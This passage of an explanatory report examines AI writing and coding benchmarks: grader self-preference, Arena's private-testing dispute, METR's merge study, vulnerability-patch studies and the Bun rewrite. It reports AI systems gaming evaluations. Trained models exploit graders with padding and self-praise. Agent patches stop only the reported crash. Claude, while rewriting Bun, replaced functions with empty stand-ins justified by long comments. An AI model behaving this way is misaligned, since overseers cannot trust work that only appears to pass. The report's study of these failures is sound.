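This result depends on whether the paired answers were really equal in quality. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. That is good agreement for deliberately difficult cases, but the two marking models may have missed some real differences in quality.

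The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models on questions where one answer was better, while Yang and colleagues tested newer models on near-ties, where even a slight preference can decide the verdict. EQ-Bench is closer to the second case because it pairs models with similar ratings. It seems reasonable to expect some self-preference there, but we can't tell from either study how many rating points it is worth.

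Hiding who wrote a text does little to reduce self-preference if the grader recognises the style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* reports that replacing a few words with synonyms reduces self-preference, but that paraphrasing the whole text can reverse this effect. In a writing test, paraphrasing would also replace the prose the grader is supposed to judge. Yang and colleagues had graders compare answers one quality at a time, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

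The simplest remedy is to use a grader that isn't being tested, or several graders from different companies. Motwani and colleagues ran EQ-Bench's fiction test with three graders. Many benchmarks take neither precaution. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, used GPT-5.2 to grade 14 models, including GPT-5.2 itself.

### Several criteria, one impression

Yang and colleagues' remedy works best if a grader can judge one quality without letting the others influence it. Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard Auto to test whether graders do this. Each grader marked answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. If the grader reached its verdict by weighing the five criteria, a formula that combines the five marks should predict that verdict fairly well.

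| Grader | Variation in verdicts that the five marks leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The unexplained part may come partly from random variation and partly from preferences the rubric doesn't mention. These models are old, and a current grader might follow its rubric more closely. But for DeepSeek-R1 without reasoning, a reader who saw all five marks would know very little about which answer the grader preferred.

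Scores on the five criteria were also closely correlated, with most pairs above 0.93. Some correlation is natural, because good answers are often good in several ways. But more complete answers should often be less concise, so a grader that ranks answers almost identically on both criteria is probably scoring its general impression each time.

A rubric with many criteria looks more thorough than it is when this happens. If k criteria vary equally and every two of them have a correlation of r, their average carries as much independent information as

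k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

separate marks. With ten unrelated criteria, r is 0 and the result is 10. With a correlation of 0.93, it is 10/9.37, or about 1.07. The other nine criteria add almost nothing to the first, and any bias in the grader's general impression affects all ten.

Surge AI's example looks much like this. The expert judge complained that the ornate story covered years after college instead of the transition the user had asked for. But EQ-Bench's grader gave that story a four-plus win for following instructions, the same margin as for originality and atmosphere.

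Converting verdicts into Elo ratings can hide the problem. The five criteria explained individual verdicts poorly, but after the conversion they explained more than 99% of the variation in the overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the ratings conceal uncertainty. Part of the improvement is legitimate, since combining many verdicts averages out random variation, but the close fit is not evidence that the grader followed its rubric.

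### What EQ-Bench corrects

EQ-Bench's documentation acknowledges many of these problems. According to the quotes and summary in *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, the fiction test controls for four biases and leaves at least five uncontrolled.

| Possible bias | What EQ-Bench does about it |
|---|---|
| Position in the pair | Judges both orders and averages |
| Length | Cuts stories to 4,000 characters |
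| Showy vocabulary | Penalises it in the criteria |
| Confused, overly poetic prose | Penalises it in the criteria |
| The grader's own writing | No control |
| Cheerful or dark tone | No control, and the direction is unknown |
| Sexual content | No control, though the grader punishes it harshly |
| The grader's taste in style and subject | No control |
| Phrases that AI models overuse | No control, but the leaderboard shows how often each model uses them |

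The first two controls change the grading procedure, so they work regardless of the grader's preferences. The next two are only instructions, and Surge AI's example shows how a grader can follow them and still reward the fault they target. There is no control for self-preference, and because the grader is a Claude model, this matters most when a Claude model and another company's model are ranked close together.

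### Writing for the grader

A developer can raise a model's score on a fiction benchmark by training it to write what the grader prefers. New or secret prompts don't help much against this, because the grader has the same preferences for every prompt. They protect coding benchmarks by keeping correct answers out of a model's training data, but a fiction prompt has no correct answer to leak.

Motwani and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a small model to write stories, rewarding it according to a grader's marks on a fixed rubric. The marks rose steadily to near the maximum. But when a different model, GPT-5.2, compared the stories with the original model's, their win rate went up and down without consistent improvement. Across five training runs, it levelled off at around 55% to 65%.

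Training worked better when the grader compared stories in pairs and received a new criterion every 100 steps. On the paper's own fiction benchmark, the model trained this way beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for the model trained on the fixed rubric. On Lech Mazur's fiction benchmark, for which the paper reported average marks, the two trained models were almost level at 80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0 for the original. Those marks alone would hardly show that one model had improved much more than the other.

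*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that appeared during training on creative writing and the penalties that its method added in response. By step 10, characters exchanged dramatic lines that contradicted each other and meant nothing. By step 25, stories ran well past 2,000 words with needless scenes. By step 50, they continued long after the climax with sentimental summaries of their own themes.

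Some models also learned to praise their own work. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained with an ordinary reward model added explanations and self-praise that averaged 417 units of length, in responses that averaged 1,872. With a grader designed to resist such tricks, the explanations and self-praise averaged 58 units, in responses that averaged 1,292. Norman and colleagues found near-zero length bias, but a grader that shows little bias on ordinary answers may still have weaknesses that a model will learn to exploit over thousands of training steps.

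Tricks that work on one grader don't always work on another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to imitate people in conversation, with a small Qwen model as the grader. The models learned to write long replies, repeat recent lines and offer several possible answers in parentheses. All of these tricks were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't used in the training. Changing graders can therefore reveal that a model has been tuned to a particular grader, though two graders with similar biases may reward the same tricks.

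These experiments show that a model can easily become tuned to a grader, even when nobody intends it. There is much less evidence about whether this has affected public leaderboards. Developers do have the opportunity, because EQ-Bench publishes its prompts and criteria and a complete run costs about $10. A developer could test many versions of a model and release the one that scored best, without training on the grader's verdicts.

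Surge AI believes that the model that wrote the ornate college story, then second on EQ-Bench, had exploited the grader by using so many literary devices. The example does show a grader rewarding bad prose. But the story would look much the same whether the model had been tuned to this grader by its developer, had trained with another grader that rewards the same style, or had learned the style from its training data.

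## Do human votes rank writing models more soundly?

A benchmark can avoid a model grader's quirks by asking people to judge instead. Two public rankings of writing do this. Arena lets anyone vote, while Surge AI's Hemingway-bench relies on professional writers.

### Open voting on Arena

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project from the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena uses a Bradley-Terry statistical model to turn the votes into ratings. Its creative-writing ranking includes only votes on requests that Arena classifies as creative writing. In November 2026, that ranking listed 425 models and about 1.5 million votes (Arena, 2026).

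Arena voters judge answers to their own requests, so they know what they were hoping for, while a hired judge has to guess. But Arena doesn't choose its voters, and they aren't typical readers. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes them as a community of model enthusiasts.

Voters may also read quickly. Surge AI says Arena's users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison, which favours confident prose and polished formatting, but it gives no measurements of how long they take. Surge AI has seen stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. A voter who skims would miss that inconsistency.

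Arena corrects for some of this by adjusting for length, headings, bold text and lists. This works for features a program can count, but stories rarely contain bullet points, and no simple count measures showy prose. The effects of style also depend on the request. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 Arena found different effects for web searches and stopped applying its usual correction to the search ranking. Style may also affect readers of fiction differently from other chatbot users.

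Human voters can also have biases like those of model graders. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary conversations with a single model, after converting 10% of these conversations into comparisons between two models. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to its rating formula for each bias.

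### The dispute over private testing

Before releasing a model, a developer can enter several private, unnamed versions on Arena and then release the one voters rate highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. It found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only a few favoured companies knew about the option. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

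Arena replied that a policy it had published in March 2024 let any developer test as many versions as Arena's system could handle. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Choosing the highest-rated of many versions can raise a score even if every developer has the chance to do it. Ratings based on a limited number of votes depend partly on luck, and the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. The versions may also really differ, in which case the developer learns which one Arena's voters like most.

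To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. This is true, but a developer that can publish the higher of two ratings still benefits from the noise.

The size of that gain is harder to establish. In one passage, Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't both be right, since testing more versions should produce a larger gain. Arena also pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after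 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure as an estimate of luck alone. For a model that wins about half of its n comparisons, the standard error of its rating is roughly

(400 / ln 10) × 2 / √n = 347 / √n

With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of 6.3 points. If a developer tests 50 equally good versions, the highest rating will on average be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the true rating. Votes cast after the developer has picked that version are equally likely to err in either direction, so the excess shrinks as they accumulate.

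However, new votes won't remove a real difference between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so luck is a less likely explanation than it was for the identical pair.

Arena considers this kind of gain legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable as long as the developer releases the version that voters liked, and other users want the same things as Arena's voters. Meta did not release the version of Llama 4 that did so well on Arena. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview that the released version was not tuned for Arena, "so it's further down" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026 the released Llama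 4 Maverick was 237th in creative writing. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which came out a month or two before it, were 71st and 119th.

Even Arena's 11 points can move a model several places in a ranking. In November 2026, only 11 points separated 7th place from 13th in Arena's creative-writing ranking, and only seven separated 1st from 4th. A model with an 11-point lead over another wins only 51.6% of their comparisons, a difference too small for readers to notice.

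Private testing also gives a developer more of the requests that Arena's visitors type, which the developer can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when the mixture was 70% Arena data. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests graded by a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much human voters would prefer the trained model. It does show that training on this kind of request can raise a score considerably, though the training brought little benefit on other tasks.

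The two sides also disagreed about how much data open models receive, mostly because they counted different sets of models. Arena disputed a figure of about 9% and gave 40.9% instead. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues report that another 29.7% went to open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose developers don't publish everything used to make them. Together the two groups received 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

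Arena has since changed several of its methods. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, which partly addresses the complaint that models from large companies received more votes. In September 2025 it added a filter for users with abnormal voting patterns. It also began marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model collects enough new votes after release.

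The preliminary label warns readers that a model's score may be due to luck, but not that its developer may have tuned it to voters' taste. Willison had asked for a note beside the top model stating how many versions its developer tried and how the rejected ones scored. Readers could then distinguish a developer whose models all do well from one that found a single version voters liked.

### Professional writers as judges

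The judges for Hemingway-bench include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. For the original ranking, they made more than 5,000 comparisons without knowing which models had written the texts. They judged each text overall and on eight qualities, including creativity, coherence and humour. The prompts include everyday requests, such as a bedtime story or an email to a landlord, and harder ones, such as a poem in the style of the 1950s Beat writers.

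Careful reading can change which story a judge prefers. One judge at first thought a story by the model Kimi K2.5 made no sense, but by the third paragraph began to find it creative and original, and preferred it to a predictable story. A voter who spent a few seconds on each might well have chosen the predictable one.

Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's grader agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. It doesn't give the average agreement or the number of comparisons. If the average were also 43%, EQ-Bench would tend to rank models in the reverse of the experts' order.

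According to Surge AI, the grader was based on Claude 3.7. In LitBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fairly good at picking the stories that Reddit users preferred, though people, not models, had written those stories. A grader that agrees fairly well with Reddit users could still agree poorly with professional writers.

A grader and an expert can differ widely, as they did on the story about leaving high school in the style of Rita Mae Brown. The expert whose comments Surge AI published gave the ornate story some credit for Brown's Southern voice and feminist commentary, but found many of its metaphors nonsensical, including one about a hound "circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". The expert thought the final paragraph, which brought back several earlier metaphors at once, read like gibberish. EQ-Bench's grader rated the story clearly more coherent than Gemini 3 Flash's plainer one,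 by three plus signs.

Readers can reasonably differ over how many metaphors are too many, but a disagreement about whether a story makes sense is more serious. The grader may have counted the repeated images as a sign of careful structure, while a human reader has to work out what they mean.

Surge AI's other example against the grader is less fair. An angry mother wanted a text message telling her partner that she was leaving and the children would stay with him. One model wrote a stiff, formal letter promising him plenty of time with them, though they would be living with him. The grader still preferred the letter, partly for its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure", and gave it a four-plus win for world and atmosphere. EQ-Bench's criteria were written for short fiction, with no claim that they work for text messages. The example is a good reason not to reuse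 a fiction grader for other kinds of writing, but it is weak evidence about EQ-Bench's ranking of fiction.

Surge AI sells human evaluation and chose both examples. They prove that such failures happen, but not how often.

Hemingway-bench's ranking looks fairly repeatable. Surge AI's *Leaderboards* listed 12 models in spring 2026, and all 12 were still ranked in late November. Their ratings had fallen by 18 to 41 points, probably because stronger models had joined, but only three of the 66 pairs had changed order. The November ratings may include the spring comparisons, so this isn't a fully independent test.

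### Where the two rankings disagree

The table shows the seven models that were in both Arena's top 15 for creative writing on 22 November 2026 and the Hemingway-bench ranking in Surge AI's *Benchmarks* later that month. The two ratings use different scales, so only the order and the gaps within each column are comparable.

| Model | Arena rating | Arena place | Hemingway-bench rating (95% interval) | Hemingway-bench place |
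|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1501 | 6 | 1110 (1091–1130) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 | 7 | 1045 (1029–1061) | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1492 | 9 | 1095 (1071–1118) | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1490 | 10 | 1093 (1069–1117) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1489 | 11 | 1042 (1026–1058) | 17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1487 | 13 | 1105 (1084–1126) | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1484 | 14 | 1056 (1031–1081) | 10 |

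Both rankings put Claude Fable 5 first among the seven, but they order 8 of the 21 pairs differently. Six of those eight involve one of the Opus models, which do much better with Arena's voters than with Surge AI's writers.

Arena's ratings imply that Claude Opus 4.6 would win about 52% of its comparisons with Gemini 3.7 Flash. On Hemingway-bench, Gemini would win about 59% if the ratings follow the usual Elo formula. The professional writers' preference for Gemini is fairly clear, since the two models' intervals don't overlap. Arena's 11-point gap could easily be noise, so its voters may have no real preference.

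The two rankings may also differ for reasons other than their readers. Hemingway-bench mixes fiction with business and everyday writing, while Arena's ranking covers only creative requests. Arena also ran most of these models at high or maximum effort, and Surge AI doesn't list the settings it used. The newest models offer no further evidence yet, because Arena's five leaders, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, were not on Hemingway-bench.

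### Best for which readers?

Experts in a single field can also disagree, and their preferences can be weak. For *Creativity Benchmark*, 678 advertising, marketing and strategy professionals made 11,012 blind comparisons of ideas that 16 models generated for 100 brands. The models ranged from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

The best model had a Bradley-Terry score of 0.18 and the worst had −0.27, on a scale that uses the natural logarithm of strength. The chance that the best beats the worst is therefore

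P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.45)) = 0.61

This is a gap of about 78 Elo points. The gap between the top and bottom models on Hemingway-bench is 361 points, which implies that the top model would beat the bottom one 89% of the time.

The marketing ideas were at most about 50 words long, so a strong model had little room to do better than the others. Inconsistent judging would also narrow the gap. The 61% figure therefore doesn't prove that the models were almost equally creative. But an agency choosing between two of them could expect its staff to prefer one model's ideas only slightly more often than the other's.

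The leader also changed with the task. DeepSeek Chat came first for campaign ideas, GPT-4o for short insights about people or products, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for deliberately wild ideas. Practitioners in Britain and Australia tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while those in the United States preferred o3. The differences between countries could reflect national taste or noise, since each model appeared in only about 1,400 comparisons in total and far fewer in any one country. *Creativity Benchmark* warns that the order within small groups may be unstable.

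Even for the same reader and brand, the best model may depend on how many ideas the reader wants. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked low for campaign ideas when practitioners compared single answers, but such comparisons can't measure how much a model's answers vary. When each model wrote ten answers to the same prompt, Gemini's were among the most varied. An agency that wants ten starting points for a discussion might prefer it to a model that writes one better idea and nine close copies.

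Hemingway-bench's combined rating hides similar differences. Surge AI's judges thought GPT-5.2 was excellent at professional emails and marketing copy but struggled with more creative work. Its low overall rating would mislead someone who only writes emails.

A claim that one model "writes best" is incomplete unless it specifies the readers and the kind of text. Arena partly addresses this by ranking models separately for different languages and for requests from fields such as law and literature. However, sorting requests by field doesn't change who votes on them. A lawyer and a curious student may both ask for a contract, and they will judge it differently.

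Narrower rankings also need enough votes of their own. In a French-language ranking in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the top model had only 179 votes and a margin of error of 47 points, and its possible rank ranged from 1st to 38th.

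## What does a benchmark score say about usable work?

Arena's voters and Surge AI's writers judge the text that a user would receive. SWE-bench checks only whether a patch passes its tests, but in a real project a maintainer must also read the patch and decide whether to merge it (add it to the project's code). In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge such patches.

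### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (which builds documentation), and one on pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 of the human-written gold patches. METR did not tell them where any patch came from.

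The maintainers were to judge each patch as they would any pull request. The main exception was that they ignored missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

They accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although the projects had already merged every one of them. A model that wrote patches exactly as good as the original programmers' would therefore score about 68%, so METR divided each model's merge rate by that figure. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, the adjusted score is

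34% / 68% = 50%

The automated scores need no such adjustment, because every gold patch passes the hidden tests.

METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the automated tests. On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 tasks, and their adjusted merge rate was about 24 percentage points lower. That gap equals a little over 40% of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points, or just over 60% of them.

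The adjustment treats the original programmers' work as the standard. If the maintainers rejected some gold patches because of real faults, a model could reach 100% while repeating those faults. The 68% baseline also comes from only 47 gold patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A raw merge rate of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Even with the baseline at the bottom of its range, the average gap would still be about 18 points.

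METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That seems low compared with OpenAI's finding that about 16% of Verified's tasks are faulty, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate that high.

### Why maintainers said no

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. Still others worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

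These faults create different amounts of work for a project. If a working patch is too long, a reviewer can ask for a shorter version in one comment. A patch that passes the tests without solving the problem is more dangerous, because a busy maintainer may trust the tests and merge it.

Models with almost the same automated score can also produce code that needs different amounts of further work. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the hidden tests don't measure.

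Small complaints about nearly finished patches can't explain most of the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments. METR had the maintainers estimate, as a percentage, how close each patch was to one they could merge, and counted any patch above 80% as a success. About 85% of the gold patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

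The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence that the gap is growing. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the automated score.

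METR acknowledges that its study has limits. It covers one benchmark and one harness, the issues were old, and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and current models may well write cleaner patches. Each model also had one attempt and no feedback from the maintainer, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write patches maintainers would accept, and it still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

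### What the tests leave out

Hidden tests check how code behaves, but not how easily someone can change it later. A model could repair SymPy's kernS function by leaving the faulty version in place and adding a corrected copy that the rest of the program calls instead. The tests would pass, but the next programmer to change how kernS reads brackets would have to work out which copy is in use. SWE-bench never has a model make further changes to code it has already patched, so making the code harder to change doesn't lower the model's score.

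Benchmarks also remove much of the uncertainty about what to build. OpenAI screened out vague descriptions when it made SWE-bench Verified, which was necessary for fair marking. But users often send vague requests, and part of a programmer's job is to work out what they want by asking questions or showing them a first version. A model taking SWE-bench can't do either, so it has to guess when a description is unclear.

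These omissions can bias scores in either direction. Ignoring maintainability makes a model's work look better than it is, but not letting the model ask questions, have its work reviewed or try again can make the work look worse.

### Working with AI and still taking longer

In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks they did with AI tools than on tasks they did without them. One might have expected a good model to save time even if its patches needed corrections, because a programmer who uses it can supply the questions and the review.

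At the time, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, which is partly why the result surprised METR. The merge study makes it a little less surprising. A developer has to read a model's patch, decide whether it is right, and correct or discard it if it isn't. An expert who already knows the code may be able to write the fix faster.

A pass rate counts finished tasks but not the time people spend checking them. The trial did measure people's time, but it tested the models and tools of early 2025 with developers who knew their projects well. Its results are weak evidence of how much time current models save, and weaker still for developers new to a codebase.

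### When a fix only stops the reported attack

Misjudging whether code is usable does the most harm in security, where attackers will look for anything the fix missed. In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, a study of how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repaired six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. Only 26.0% of the patches removed the vulnerability without creating another or wrongly changing what the program did.

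Another 20.1% removed the vulnerability but damaged something else, for example by rejecting valid input as well as malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both. These figures cover the 6,080 patches that remained after 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

More than a third of the patches that removed the vulnerability were still fragile. One of the six vulnerabilities was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, which passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. Both models often patched this by making particular characters in the text harmless, but an attacker may find another way to write the same command. A sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one.

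The 26% is a poor estimate of how often AI repairs a typical vulnerability. In the full paper, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain that they chose only vulnerabilities whose official fixes were complex. They also varied the instructions, some of which gave wrong information about the cause or the repair. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler writes that news reports often left out the restriction to complex cases.

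Wheeler also summarises a critical review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which objected that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. The clean-fix rate fell to 15% with wrong guidance and rose only to 31% when 1Password gave the models carefully checked guidance, so wrong guidance can't explain most of the low score. More reasoning and freedom to test might have helped more than correct guidance did.

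Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) as blocking the attack that came with the task, but the firm says in its review that this figure is too generous as a measure of repair. Trail of Bits had some stake in the argument, because 1Password's paper had criticised patches from an OpenAI project in which the firm was a partner.

Two other weaknesses are harder to answer. The outcome figures average the verdicts of the same two models that wrote the patches, with people reviewing disagreements, so the figures depend on model graders whose accuracy is uncertain. The study also has no human baseline, as flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) points out. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of human fixes that projects had already merged. Without a comparable figure for security patches, we can't tell how much of the 74% failure rate is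 due to AI and how much to the difficulty of the job. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) lists further problems with the paper, including arithmetic errors and the omission of earlier research.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it applies several standards to the same patches. It has 213 vulnerabilities from 32 C and C++ projects, each with an input that makes the program crash. Earlier benchmarks often checked only whether such an input still crashed the program after it was patched.

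| Standard | Share of tasks that the three best agents passed |
|---|---|
| The supplied input no longer crashes the program | Over 97% |
| Related attacks also fail | 75–82% |
| Related attacks fail, and the program still handles ordinary inputs correctly | About half |

One of their examples shows how a patch can pass the first check and be useless. In the programming language mruby, a function call normally passes its values one at a time, but a call with 15 or more packs them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, one kind of call with 15 values did not pack them. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first value as a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

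The human fix corrected the number in the compiler. The AI agent's patch instead checked whether the first value was a list at the place where the crash occurred. This stops the reported crash. But if the first value is a list, it passes the check, and the program uses the list's contents instead of the 15 values it was given, producing a wrong answer without an error message. A similar call involving arrays can still read the wrong memory.

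Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause lies away from the crash, so the success rate for easier repairs is probably higher than half. Their last check may also sometimes be too strict, because it compares the program's results with those of the reference fix, and a valid repair could handle an ambiguous input differently. But task difficulty can't explain the fall from 97% to about half, since the tasks are the same in every row.

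A larger budget didn't solve the problem. Performance levelled off well before spending reached five times the normal amount, and there were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved. If the only feedback an agent gets is whether one input still crashes the program, it has little reason to use extra time to keep looking for the cause.

### What models can do with better feedback

Better feedback made a very large rewrite possible for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that had caused problems in Bun for years.

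Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others reviewed it. The reviewers did not see the first copy's reasoning, and their only job was to find reasons the code was wrong. Another copy then applied their corrections. Sumner tried this process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the busiest times, about 64 copies worked at once.

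When they had translated every file, none of the code worked. A benchmark that allowed one attempt would have scored it zero. Claude then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failures in Bun's own tests. The first full run on Bun's test servers had 972 failing test files. Two days later there were 23, and by the end there were none on any of the six platforms.

Sumner watched for bad habits and changed the instructions when he found one. Once, when asked to make the code compile, Claude began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He writes that the problem stopped within a few hours.

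Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work. He did not measure this, and he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. But the Rust version has been in use since June 2026, when Anthropic began shipping it inside its coding tool, Claude Code. Willison confirmed that Claude Code includes it by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy.

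No SWE-bench score could have predicted this, because the benchmark has no tasks of that size and gives the model no reviewers. In this respect, the scores understate what models can do. The METR merge study may also understate it, since a reviewer could have passed many of the complaints about style and project conventions back to the model.

Bun was also an unusually good candidate for a rewrite. The old program defined almost exactly what the new one should do. Bun's tests, which make over a million checks, are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. Few projects start with either advantage. An engineer who knew the code also supervised the work for most of the 11 days.

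Even these tests missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the Zig code updated a record of changed files inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Claude translated it into a similar-looking Rust assertion, which Rust leaves out of the version that users receive. The update therefore ran for developers but not for users, and some users' web pages stopped refreshing automatically after an edit.

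It's too soon to know how easy the new code will be to maintain. Sumner had Claude keep it close to the original so that his team would recognise it, and says it feels very similar to work with. About 4% of it is in blocks where Rust allows operations it can't check for safety, partly because Bun relies on libraries in other languages. The team plans to reduce that share.

### Longer tasks and tasks without an answer key

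One successful rewrite can't show how often such projects succeed. METR tries to measure how well models do on long tasks more systematically, with what it calls a time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take such people two hours, regardless of how long the model itself works.

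The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that it needed longer tasks because most of those in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

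These results are a strong reason not to apply the failure rates from METR's merge study to current models. A model that can complete a 27-hour task half the time is far more capable than one that resolves short bug reports. But a model's time horizon also depends on what counts as success. In the merge study, METR used the SWE-bench tasks to calculate rough horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were about 50 minutes when success meant passing hidden tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers' approval. The sixfold difference is hard to dismiss, even though both estimates are imprecise because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

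The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error that large, the new result of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR counted only successful human attempts, which probably made the horizons too short, since accounting for failures raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of improvement is better established than the length of task that any particular model can handle.

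METR also included work that has no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on such hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower starting point than in coding.

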